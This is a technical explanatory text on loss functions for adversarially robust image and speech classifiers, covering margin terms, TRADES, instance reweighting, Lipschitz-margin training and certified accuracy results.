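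A network can have both a short parameter vector and a small distance, as a calculation with 1,000 orthogonal inputs shows. Each input has 3,072 entries and a length of about 55, and half of the inputs are in each class. The following two networks both give every example φ = 1.

- **Two neurons.** One neuron responds to the sum of all the inputs in the first class and the other to the sum of all those in the second. The squares of the parameters add up to about 1.6. Every example lies about 1.75 from the boundary.
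- **A thousand neurons.** Each neuron responds to one example, and its bias keeps it at zero on all the others. The squares of the parameters add up to about 2,001. Every example lies at least 13.8 from the boundary.

The first network is far better when measured by ‖θ‖, because it reuses the same weights for 500 examples. Reusing them also adds up the influence of 500 directions, so a small step along all of them at once can cancel φ.

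The limit on the number of examples is restrictive, since CIFAR-10 has many more training images than entries per image. Vardi and colleagues can drop this limit if few enough examples attain the smallest φ in the trained network. In their experiments, the same kind of perturbation also flipped almost all the labels in datasets with many more than d examples.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, remove the limit by assuming that the data form clusters. The cluster centres must be nearly orthogonal and not too numerous, but each cluster can contain any number of examples. Two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained by gradient flow, then classify new examples well, so the implicit bias does help accuracy. However, they are still vulnerable on these examples to ℓ2 perturbations much shorter than √d, although robust networks exist.

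However, the choice of activation can matter. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) considers similar clustered data but replaces the ReLU with a polynomial version. Gradient flow then leads to a network that is accurate and robust.

None of these theorems applies directly to an image classifier with many layers, and raw photographs are far from orthogonal to one another because their pixel values are all positive. The theorems still refute the general claim that cross-entropy's implicit margin makes a separate margin term unnecessary. They don't show that adding such a term solves the problem, which has to be tested experimentally.

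### Why a margin term needs cross-entropy

Training on the margin term alone fails for a different reason. R gives no useful direction on a misclassified input. Ding and colleagues set R to zero for such inputs, and it stays zero when the parameters change slightly. If R were instead the unsigned distance to the boundary, increasing it would push a misclassified image deeper into the wrong region.

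A margin term that skips misclassified inputs would ignore most images at the start of training. An untrained network with ten classes gets about one image in ten right, so only about 13 images in a batch of 128 would contribute. Such a term also has bad solutions, because a network that labels one image correctly, with R above γ, and gets all the others wrong would have a margin loss of zero.

Cross-entropy has its strongest effect on the images that the margin term leaves out. At φ = −5, the cross-entropy loss falls at a rate of 0.993 per unit of φ, close to the maximum of 1. Once φ is large and cross-entropy has almost no effect, the margin term can still increase R.

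Elsayed and colleagues' margin term is a partial exception, because its signed distance also penalises misclassified images. Even so, they found that adding cross-entropy made training on MNIST easier and faster.

### What λ, γ and burn-in do

The weight λ has to make two quantities with different units comparable. Cross-entropy is about 0.69 for an undecided two-class example. With γ = 16/255, the term max(0, γ − R) is at most 0.063 for a correctly classified image, so with λ = 1 it would add little to the loss. If λ is too small, the network trains almost as it would on cross-entropy alone, and if it is too large, the network may increase R but lose clean accuracy.

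A value of λ chosen for one margin term cannot be reused for another. Brooks and colleagues set λ to 25 for Elsayed and colleagues' margin term and to 1,000 for Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which penalises small margins exponentially.

The threshold γ limits the penalty to images whose distance from the decision boundary is less than γ. With γ = 16/255, images at distances of 4/255, 12/255 and 40/255 have penalties of 12/255, 4/255 and zero. Without a threshold, a loss that rewarded the average distance would improve as much by increasing the third image's distance from 40/255 to 48/255 as by increasing the first's from 4/255 to 12/255. Only the increase for the first image adds protection against a budget of 8/255, because the third is already beyond that distance. γ has the same units as ε, but it is a training target and need not equal the attacker's budget.

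Burn-in is a first phase of training on cross-entropy alone. The network learns to classify most images correctly, so that enough examples have a meaningful R when the margin term is added. This matters most when the margin term skips misclassified inputs. Brooks and colleagues used a burn-in of 25 epochs for DyART. Burn-in also saves computation when the method needs a computationally intensive search for the boundary, because the search is not run while the network still gets most images wrong.

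### TRADES: penalising disagreement instead of distance

A hybrid loss does not have to contain a distance. TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019, also adds a second term to cross-entropy, and Brooks and colleagues list it among the margin-maximisation methods. If p(x) denotes the network's probabilities for the input x, the loss is

L(x, y) = CE(x, y) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

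KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all classes i of p_i(x) log(p_i(x)/p_i(x + δ)). It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. As in adversarial training, an attack searches for the perturbation δ that makes the divergence largest.

The second term does not use the true label. On a misclassified image, it keeps the wrong prediction stable while cross-entropy pushes the network towards the true label, so the term is meaningful from the first training step and needs no burn-in. It would be useless on its own, because a network that gives every image the same probabilities has no disagreement to penalise.

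TRADES also penalises changes in probability that a margin term would ignore. Suppose the worst perturbation within ε lowers the true class's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 in a two-class problem. The divergence is about 0.23, but a margin term with γ = ε would be zero because the predicted label stays the same and R exceeds ε. However, TRADES uses only inputs within the budget, so it gives the same loss to two images with the same probabilities there, even if one has a boundary just past ε and the other has a boundary five times as far away. A margin term with a larger γ can distinguish between them.

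## Penalising or weighting by the logit gap

The margin methods that need the least compute use the logit margin φ instead of the distance R, so they don't have to search for the decision boundary. Some add a penalty for small logit margins to the cross-entropy loss. Others keep the usual loss but give more weight to the images that seem easiest to attack.

### A penalty on small gaps

Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, adds two terms to cross-entropy and calls the method MaCS:

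L = CE(x, y) + λ · max(0, γ − φ(x))² + μ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̃))

The margin term is a squared hinge, with λ = 0.1. Its threshold γ is a logit gap, not a distance, and equals 1 in all the main experiments. The consistency term, with μ = 0.5, measures the divergence between the network's probabilities for x and those for x̃, a copy of x with mild random noise and blur. TRADES uses the same divergence but searches for the worst perturbation instead of drawing one at random.

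When the logit gap φ is below the threshold γ, the margin term raises the true logit and lowers the strongest wrong one, each at a rate of 2λ(γ − φ). The gradient is zero above the threshold. Khazem chose a squared penalty because its gradient changes smoothly and grows as the gap shrinks. The table compares this rate with that of cross-entropy for two classes.

| φ | Cross-entropy | Margin term, λ = 0.1 |
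|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0 |

The margin term is strongest on misclassified images, where cross-entropy is also strong, and it stops acting at φ = 1, where cross-entropy is still active. It therefore has no effect on an image with φ = 5 that lies close to the boundary, which a distance-based term would correct.

Suppose the true class has probability 0.9 on the original image x and 0.7 on the noisy copy x̃. A gradient step on the consistency term raises the true-class logit on x̃ at a rate of 0.2 and lowers it on x at a rate of about 0.12 (both before multiplying by μ). The term thus makes the network more confident on the noisy copy and less confident on the original.

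Khazem gives two theoretical reasons for this design. One is a known bound on the error rate for new, unaltered images, which is lower when fewer training images have a gap below γ. The bound also grows with the norms of the network's weights, so scaling up the last layer to widen the gaps does not by itself lower the bound.

The other reason is a local version of the lower bound φ/L on R. Suppose that, within some radius r of x, the gap between the true logit and any other logit changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance. Then the prediction holds for every perturbation shorter than both r and φ/L. The margin term should raise φ, and the consistency term should lower L. Khazem concedes that the consistency term's effect on L is only indirect, because stable probabilities under sampled noise do not bound L in the worst direction. Lipschitz-constrained networks bound L by design.

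### What the MaCS experiments measured

Khazem fine-tuned seven ImageNet-pretrained architectures on six image datasets. With ResNet-50, MaCS raised clean accuracy from 87.6 to 91.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4 to 69.2 per cent on CIFAR-100. It had higher accuracy than cross-entropy and three other training methods in 27 of 38 combinations of dataset and architecture.

The margin term contributed little by itself. On CIFAR-100 with another network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, adding it to cross-entropy raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Adding only the consistency term raised accuracy by 0.7 points, and adding both raised it by 2.1.

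MaCS also improved calibration, the agreement between the network's probabilities and how often it is right. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, the average calibration error was 24.6 per cent with cross-entropy and 3.1 per cent with MaCS. Much of this gain can also be achieved by rescaling the logits after training. Dividing all of them by one constant, which changes no prediction, reduced the error to 3.4 per cent for the cross-entropy network and 2.7 per cent for MaCS.

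The "robust" accuracy in these experiments is the average accuracy on images with synthetic corruptions, such as noise, blur and simulated weather. It rose from 39.9 to 43.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. A breakdown by corruption type shows gains of 2.7 points for noise and 2.3 for blur, which resemble the training perturbations, but only 0.8 for weather and 1.3 for digital distortions.

Khazem did not test MaCS against any adversarial attacks, such as PGD, APGD-CE or AutoAttack. The stated aim of MaCS is robustness to corruptions, so this does not undermine its main claims. But it is not known whether MaCS improves on the zero robust accuracy that Brooks and colleagues measured for plain cross-entropy at 8/255.

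### Why a larger gap can come with a smaller distance

Rescaling the logits widens the gap but leaves the distance unchanged, as in the earlier example. Khazem checked for this on CIFAR-100. MaCS raised the mean gap by 58 per cent, from 2.31 to 3.64, but the length of the logit vector by only about 5 per cent, so rescaling alone cannot explain the increase.

A network can also widen its gaps by relying on many more pixels, which gives an attacker more to change. Suppose a two-class linear classifier uses one pixel, with value 0.5 and weight 1. Training then adds a weight of 1 on each of a hundred other pixels, all with value 0.01. The table gives the MaCS loss before and after this change. The consistency term is averaged over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the level Khazem uses.

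| | One pixel | 101 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.474 | 0.201 |
| Margin term, times 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Consistency term, times 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Total loss | 0.500 | 0.239 |
| ℓ∞ distance to the boundary | 0.5 | 0.015 |

The gap triples and the loss halves, but the distance falls from 0.5 to less than 4/255. The consistency term increases because noise now moves φ about ten times as much, but it is too small to matter here. The more robust classifier would have the lower total loss only if μ were above about 4, eight times Khazem's value.

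For small noise with standard deviation σ and two classes, the average consistency term is approximately

½ σ² · p(1 − p) · ‖∇φ‖₂²

where p is the probability of the true class. So the term does penalise a steep φ, which is the right quantity to reduce. However, the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at φ = 0 to 0.007 at φ = 5, so the penalty almost disappears on confident images, including those near the boundary.

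The same factor casts doubt on Khazem's suggestion that the consistency term keeps the logits small. For an image with φ = 2, multiplying all logits by five makes the expression about 90 times smaller. Scaling up the logits increases the expression only for images where φ is close to zero.

Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 weights, noise at Khazem's level typically moves the gap by only about 0.055, even though it is about three times the budget of 8/255. An attack within the budget moves the gap by 0.96.

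Khazem's empirical check of the theory divides the mean gap by the average change in the logits per unit of random noise. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, this ratio rose from 0.47 to 1.03. In a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, the average change in φ along a random direction is about 70 times smaller than the change along the worst one, so such a ratio can be far larger than R. The underlying numbers also need checking, because Khazem reports the same two mean gaps, 2.31 and 3.64, for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, although the networks' accuracies differ by more than eight points.

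### Dividing the gap by the weights of the last layer

Most classifiers end in a linear layer, which makes it possible to remove the effect of rescaling that layer. Let h(x) be the features, the inputs to the last layer, so that z_j = w_j · h(x) + b_j. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, divide each gap by the norm of the difference between the two weight vectors:

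m_j(x) = (z_y(x) − z_j(x)) / ‖w_y − w_j‖₂

This is the distance formula for a linear classifier, applied to h(x) instead of x. For a correctly classified input, the smallest m_j, written m, is therefore the exact ℓ2 distance *in feature space* from h(x) to the nearest tie.

Mousavi and colleagues smooth this minimum, much as the soft logit margin smooths the maximum in φ:

m_τ(x) = −τ log Σ_{j≠y} exp(−m_j(x)/τ)

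The margin m_τ is never larger than m and at most τ log(K − 1) smaller. The loss is CE − λ · m_τ, with λ = 2 and τ = 0.1. The margin term has no threshold, so an example far from the boundary contributes as much to the margin gradient as one close to it.

They apply this loss to three large pretrained speech models, which turn recordings into features. They first train each model, without labels, to keep its features stable when an attacker alters the audio. They then freeze the model, train a linear classifier on its features with cross-entropy, and refine that classifier with the margin loss, using unaltered recordings. Freezing matters because training could otherwise multiply the features and the last layer's biases by ten, which would increase every m tenfold without moving the boundary in input space.

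A large m protects an input only if its features do not move too far. The prediction is safe if

‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₂ < m(x)

for every permitted δ. Suppose two recordings both have m = 2. If the worst perturbation moves the features of one by 1 and those of the other by 3, only the first has a guarantee. The exact distance in feature space can therefore be a poor guide to R, as Ngnawé and colleagues found for two networks trained to maximise input margins.

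Mousavi and colleagues tested the three models on four tasks: recognising keywords, spoken commands, speakers and emotions. The attacker could add a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to about 3 per cent of the recording's. A recording counted as robust only if the model still classified it correctly under each of four attacks: APGD-CE, an attack that minimises m, one that moves the features as far as possible, and one that shapes the perturbation to be hard to hear.

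Stabilising the features raised robust accuracy by 46.4 percentage points on average. The margin stage added another 4.0 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Smoothing clearly helped on one of the models, Wav2Vec2, where the soft minimum added 4.2 points and the plain minimum added 1.7. Training the classifier on adversarial examples instead gave 2.7 points more robust accuracy than the margin stage, but 2.1 points less clean accuracy.

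The scores depended on the attack. For spoken commands with Wav2Vec2, accuracy was 73.1 per cent under APGD-CE, 68.3 under the attack on m, and 66.7 under all four attacks. All the attacks use gradients, so they could miss some gradient masking. The margin stage started from stabilised models in every test, so the gain of 4.0 points may not carry over to a network that has not been stabilised.

### Weighting images by how easily an attack succeeds

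Another approach keeps adversarial training and changes only how much each image counts. The loss becomes the sum of ω · CE(x + δ, y) over the images, where PGD finds δ as usual and the weight ω is larger for images that seem closer to the boundary.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, propose a method of this kind, GAIRAT. It estimates the distance by κ, the number of PGD steps that an image withstands before its label changes. With at most K steps, the weight is

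ω = ½ (1 + tanh(c + 5(1 − 2κ/K)))

where c is an adjustable constant. The method then divides the weights by their sum over the batch. With c = 0 and K = 10, ω is almost 1 for an image that the network already misclassifies, 0.5 for one that withstands five steps, and 0.00005 for one that withstands all ten.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues justify such uneven weights by arguing that networks have too little capacity to fit every adversarial example. Even large networks hardly reached zero error on adversarial training images within 100 epochs. As training goes on, more images withstand the attack, and they argue that these outweigh the few that the network still needs to learn. Robust accuracy on the test images then falls while the fit to the training images keeps improving. In their main comparison with ordinary adversarial training, they weight all images equally for the first 30 epochs as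 a burn-in.

With a large network, GAIRAT raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.0 to 57.8 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. The paper reports no AutoAttack results in its main comparison and acknowledges that the method does not resist all attacks equally well.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, replace the step count with a difference of probabilities:

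PM = p_y − max over j ≠ y of p_j

MAIL usually computes PM on the attacked image x + δ. It weights each example by 1/(1 + exp(s(PM − β))), rescaled so that the weights average 1 over the batch. The weight falls as PM rises, with s controlling how sharply it falls and β setting the midpoint of the fall. The paper combines this weighting with two losses.

- **MAIL-AT** weights the cross-entropy of ordinary adversarial training, with s = 10 and β = −0.5. Before rescaling, the weight is 0.993 at PM = −1 but only 0.007 at PM = 0. Training therefore concentrates on images that the attack has already flipped with high confidence, and nearly ignores those that it has only just brought to the boundary.
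- **MAIL-TRADES** weights only the divergence term of TRADES, with s = 2 and β = 0. The weight ranges from 0.88 to 0.12, so every image keeps some influence, and the cross-entropy on the original images has no weights at all.

### Results under AutoAttack

Xu and colleagues later retrained several of these methods to compare them with their own method, DyART. The table shows their results alongside those of Wang and colleagues, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The two groups used similar but not identical networks.

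| Method | 100-step PGD, Wang and colleagues | AutoAttack, Wang and colleagues | AutoAttack, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.43% | 48.46% | 53.20% |
| TRADES | 54.88% | 53.40% | 54.28% |
| GAIRAT | 58.74% | 40.30% | 38.16% |
| MAIL-AT | 58.86% | 47.10% | not tested |
| MAIL-TRADES | 57.40% | 53.90% | 50.14% |

GAIRAT beats adversarial training by 9 points under PGD but loses to it under AutoAttack, by 8 points in one comparison and 15 in the other. Both groups find this reversal, so GAIRAT's apparent gain is very unlikely to be real robustness.

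The evidence on MAIL-TRADES is mixed. The method did half a point better than TRADES in its inventors' test and 4 points worse in the retest by Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues had a competing method to promote, but they chose each method's settings for the best robust accuracy at 8/255. Plain adversarial training also gained almost 5 points between the two studies, so differences in the training set-up can outweigh the effect of the weights.

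*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) showed that GAIRAT is less robust than a standard PGD attack suggests. Multiplying the logits by ten before the softmax inside the attack reduced the network's robust accuracy from 53.8 to 43.9 per cent. The same change made the attack weaker against ordinary adversarial training. Increasing the number of PGD steps to 200 hardly affected GAIRAT's score, so a longer attack alone would not have revealed the problem.

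They attribute the drop to stronger gradients. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the gradient's direction probably matters more than its size. The cross-entropy gradient pushes the input towards every wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. If the logits are close together, this push is spread over many classes. Multiplying the logits by ten concentrates it on the wrong class with the highest logit. If two wrong classes have logits of 1.0 and 0.8, the multiplication raises the ratio of their probabilities from 1.2 to 7.4.

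### Why the estimates mislead

The step count κ is a crude measure of distance to the boundary. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues approximate this distance by κ times the step size. In their experiments with ten steps of 2/255, this estimate places an image that withstands the whole attack 20/255 from the boundary, but the attack can change a pixel value by at most 8/255, a limit it can reach in four steps. After the fourth step, κ mostly reflects how hard the search is, and every image that survives the attack gets the same value, whether its boundary lies just beyond that limit or far away.

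The count also depends on the path of the attack. Wang and colleagues describe an image on which ordinary PGD stalled after about 14 steps and had still not succeeded after 50, while a version with momentum and an adaptive step size changed the label at step 15. GAIRAT would treat such an image as safe and give it almost no weight in training. A network can then lower its weighted loss by making images hard for PGD to attack, without moving the boundary away from them.

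MAIL's PM varies continuously, but on attacked images it still depends on where PGD ends. If the attack stalls, PM is too high and the weight too low. PM also changes with the scale of the logits. For two classes it equals tanh(φ/2), so for an image with φ = 0.5, multiplying the logits by ten raises PM from 0.24 to 0.99. The image's weight falls, although its distance to the boundary does not change.

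## Bounding the network's sensitivity so that the logit gap guarantees a distance

The losses in the previous section can widen the logit gap φ without increasing the distance R, because nothing limits how fast the logits change as the input changes. If that rate has a known limit, raising φ raises a lower bound on R. Computing this bound takes only one forward pass.

### From a gap to a guaranteed distance

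Suppose φ has Lipschitz constant L, so that |φ(x) − φ(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for any two inputs. For a correctly classified x, the closest boundary point lies at distance R(x), and φ is zero there. The value of φ therefore falls from φ(x) to zero over a distance of R(x), which is possible only if φ(x) ≤ L · R(x). Dividing by L gives

R(x) ≥ φ(x) / L

The earlier example φ(x) = 4 − x² shows that the bound can underestimate R. At x = 1, φ is 3 and R is 1. Between 0 and 2 the slope of φ is never steeper than 4, so the bound is 3/4.

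It is usually easier to bound the whole list of logits z than φ itself. Suppose that ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every δ. The gap between the true class y and a wrong class j is the dot product of z with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gap changes by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. The same limit holds for every wrong class, and therefore

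R(x) ≥ φ(x) / (√2 · L)

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves this form and builds a training method on it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) extends it to any ℓp norm by replacing √2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ∞ the factor is 2, because the true logit can fall by L‖δ‖ while a wrong one rises by the same amount.

Papers on CIFAR-10 usually report ℓ2 budgets of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. With L = 1, a guarantee at the first budget requires a logit gap of √2 × 36/255, or about 0.20, and the other two require gaps of about 0.40 and 0.60. All three budgets are smaller than the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 common in AutoAttack tests.

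Rescaling the logits no longer helps, because multiplying them by ten also multiplies L by ten and leaves φ/L unchanged. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) uses the same fact to answer the objection that networks with L = 1 are too simple. Dividing an ordinary network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with L = 1 and the same predictions, so requiring L = 1 rules out no decision boundary. With two classes, the signed distance to a given boundary is itself a function with L = 1, and for that function the bound on R is exact.

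### Finding L

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. Under the ℓ2 norm, a linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a vector, and ReLU's constant is 1.

This product can be much larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged and have a constant of 1. Using L = 100 instead of L = 1 makes the guaranteed distance 100 times smaller.

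One remedy is to compute the product during training and let the loss push it down. Another is to build each layer so that its constant cannot exceed 1, usually with orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This matrix reverses a vector's component in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so W is orthogonal whenever V's columns are independent. Training can therefore adjust V freely.

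The guarantee fails if a layer's real constant is larger than the assumed one. Lai and colleagues note that some earlier constructions approximate an orthogonal matrix by a series or an iteration. In their tests, one of these started from ordinary random weights and had not produced an orthogonal matrix even after 50 iterations.

### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues take the first route and put L into the loss. The user picks a distance ε that the network should withstand. At each training step the method does the following.

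1. Compute the logits as usual.
2. Estimate the spectral norm of each linear layer and combine the layers' constants into L. This adds about as much computation as one extra image in the batch.
3. Add √2 · ε · L to every wrong logit.
4. Apply cross-entropy to the adjusted logits, and differentiate through L as well.

With two classes, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−(φ − √2 · ε · L)))

The term in the inner brackets is the smallest gap that the Lipschitz bound allows within ε of the image. The loss is therefore an upper bound on the cross-entropy an attacker can reach within that distance. Adversarial training with PGD instead minimises a lower bound on the worst-case cross-entropy, because its attack may not find the maximum. If an image's adjusted loss is below log 2, the image is guaranteed to be classified correctly everywhere within ε.

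The network can lower this loss by raising φ or lowering L. Take an image with φ = 2 in a network with L = 10, and let ε be 0.5. The adjusted gap is 2 − 7.07 = −5.07, so the loss is about 5.08, compared with 0.127 for ordinary cross-entropy. Multiplying all the logits by ten would almost eliminate ordinary cross-entropy but raise the adjusted loss to about 51, so the network must increase φ relative to L instead. Once the image is guaranteed to be more than ε from the boundary, scaling up the logits lowers its loss again. Cross-entropy therefore still saturates, but at a distance of ε from the boundary instead of at the boundary itself.

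Tsuzuku and colleagues note that if ε is too large for the data, constant functions become optimal, because they have L = 0 and incur no penalty.

On a small network for 28 by 28 pixel images, ordinary training gave a computed L about 40 times the steepest slope that a search could find, and the median guaranteed ℓ2 distance was 0.012. Lipschitz-margin training reduced the ratio to 1.4 and raised the median guarantee to 1.02. Adversarial examples for the ordinarily trained network had a median distance of 0.97, so Lipschitz-margin training guaranteed a distance greater than this for half the images.

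The method did less well on a 16-layer network for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Clean accuracy fell from 98.3 to 96.4 per cent, and the guaranteed distance exceeded 0.029 for just over half the test images. A modified network trained with ε = 0.1 raised that distance to 0.08, but its clean accuracy was 86 per cent.

### Why the loss still matters when L is fixed

If L is fixed at 1, the logit gaps are bounded. Two training images from different classes at distance d have input margins that add up to at most d, so a larger guarantee for one can mean a smaller guarantee for the other. The loss determines how training divides this distance between them.

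Béthune and colleagues show that a constant inside cross-entropy controls much of this choice. They consider two classes and a network whose gap φ itself has Lipschitz constant 1, so that R ≥ φ, and multiply the gap by a temperature τ:

CE_τ = log(1 + exp(−τφ)) = log 2 − τφ/2 + τ²φ²/8 − …

When τ is small, the terms after τφ/2 hardly matter, so minimising the average loss amounts to maximising the average gap. All images then have almost the same influence. At τ = 0.1, an image with φ = 1 has 95 per cent of the influence of an image on the boundary. At τ = 10, it has less than 0.01 per cent, so training concentrates on images that are misclassified or close to the boundary.

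A small example shows the effect on accuracy. Six training examples lie on a line: two of class A at 0, one of class B at 1, one of class A at 2 and two of class B at 3. The classifier is a function whose slope is at most 1 in absolute value, and it predicts A where the function is positive and B where it is negative. The table gives the gaps that minimise the loss.

| τ | Gap of the four outer examples | Gap of the two inner examples | Average gap |
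|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.06 | −0.06 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

At τ = 0.1 the best function is a straight slope that misclassifies both inner examples, because the large gaps of the other four make up for the errors. At τ = 10 the function zigzags, classifies everything correctly and gives all six examples a guaranteed distance of about half a unit. Béthune and colleagues prove that for some pairs of classes that do not overlap, every function that maximises the average gap, which is the objective in the small-τ limit, has an error rate close to one half.

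Using a temperature τ with L = 1 is equivalent to using τ = 1 with a Lipschitz constant of τ. An ordinary network can therefore raise its effective temperature by increasing its weights, but a network with a fixed L cannot. *LiST* (2026) reports that a network with L = 1 was much less accurate than one with L = 32. Béthune and colleagues attribute such results partly to the default τ = 1. By tuning the loss, they reached 88.2 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network. They also fitted random labels on CIFAR-100 with 99.96 per cent training accuracy, so the limit on L did not stop the network from learning a very complicated boundary. These accuracies did not come with large robustness guarantees, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments, changing τ traded clean accuracy against robust accuracy.

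### Margin terms for networks with a fixed L

Several losses reward the gap explicitly. Certificate regularisation, which Lai and colleagues credit to Singla and colleagues (2022), subtracts a multiple of the gap from cross-entropy:

CE(x, y) − λ · max(0, φ(x))

With L fixed, the network cannot increase this reward by scaling up its logits. But the term has no threshold, so it keeps rewarding wider gaps on images already far from the boundary. It also switches on abruptly at φ = 0 and does not help with misclassified images. Lai and colleagues found that it tends to widen the gaps but lower clean accuracy.

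The EMMA loss (Efficiently Margin Maximization, 2023) is closer to Lipschitz-margin training. It also changes the wrong classes' logits before cross-entropy, but it adjusts the amount dynamically up to a target budget. Lai and colleagues use it with a target of 108/255 on CIFAR-10 for the first layer of their network, whose Lipschitz constant they regularise instead of fixing.

Their own proposal, the logit annealing loss, limits the reward for large gaps:

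L = −T (1 − p_y)^β log p_y

To compute the probability p_y, they first subtract ξ from the true logit and then divide all the logits by T. The division is the inverse of multiplying by τ. They set T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. Subtracting 2 from the true logit has the same effect as adding 2 to every wrong one, as Lipschitz-margin training would do with L = 1 and a distance of 1.41. The factor (1 − p_y)^β reduces an image's loss as p_y rises.

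For the two-class case, the table compares how fast the three losses fall as φ rises. Certificate regularisation uses λ = 0.5, as in Lai and colleagues' comparison.

| φ | Cross-entropy | With certificate regularisation | Logit annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.0004 |

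Logit annealing pushes strongly to widen the gap up to about 0.6, the gap needed for a guarantee at 108/255, but its effect has almost disappeared at a gap of 2. Certificate regularisation keeps pushing at a rate of at least 0.5 however large the gap is.

Lai and colleagues justify the fade-out with a theorem that a network with a small L cannot give every training image a large gap. The theorem's bound is too loose to be informative for images because it depends on the average length of the inputs. A CIFAR-10 image whose values average 0.5 has a length of at least 27, which makes the lower limit on the loss negative. The researchers' measurements are better evidence, since no training image in the networks they examined had a gap above 2.0, even with a larger weight on certificate regularisation.

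On CIFAR-100, the median guaranteed distance was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. The distances varied less with logit annealing than with certificate regularisation. In a small network on CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with logit annealing raised the share of images with a guarantee at 108/255 from 29.2 to 32.6 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. In a larger network, the same change made little difference, raising the share at 36/255 by 0.4 points and lowering it at 108/255 by 0.5.

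### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which its prediction is guaranteed not to change under any perturbation of size up to ε. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under any particular attack. At an ℓ2 budget of 108/255, one CIFAR-10 network of Lai and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 40.4 per cent and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 62.6 per cent, so its true robust accuracy lies between these figures.

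The next table gives results for their best-known configuration, BRONet with logit annealing, under ℓ2 budgets. Some versions also train on synthetic images from a generative model. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Synthetic images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
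| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 million | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | none | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet | none | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | 2 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |

Extra data helps far more than the choice of loss. On CIFAR-10, the synthetic images raise certified accuracy at 108/255 by 12 points and clean accuracy by 5.6. Without them, larger guarantees come with lower clean accuracy. AOL, an older design, certifies 49.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255, 6.5 points more than BRONet, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6 per cent.

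Making the network larger may also help. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains networks with L = 1 and one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, where earlier designs stopped improving at much smaller sizes. It updates the orthogonal matrices directly and replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features, which preserve length exactly. It reports gains of up to 8 per cent in certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 budget of 1.

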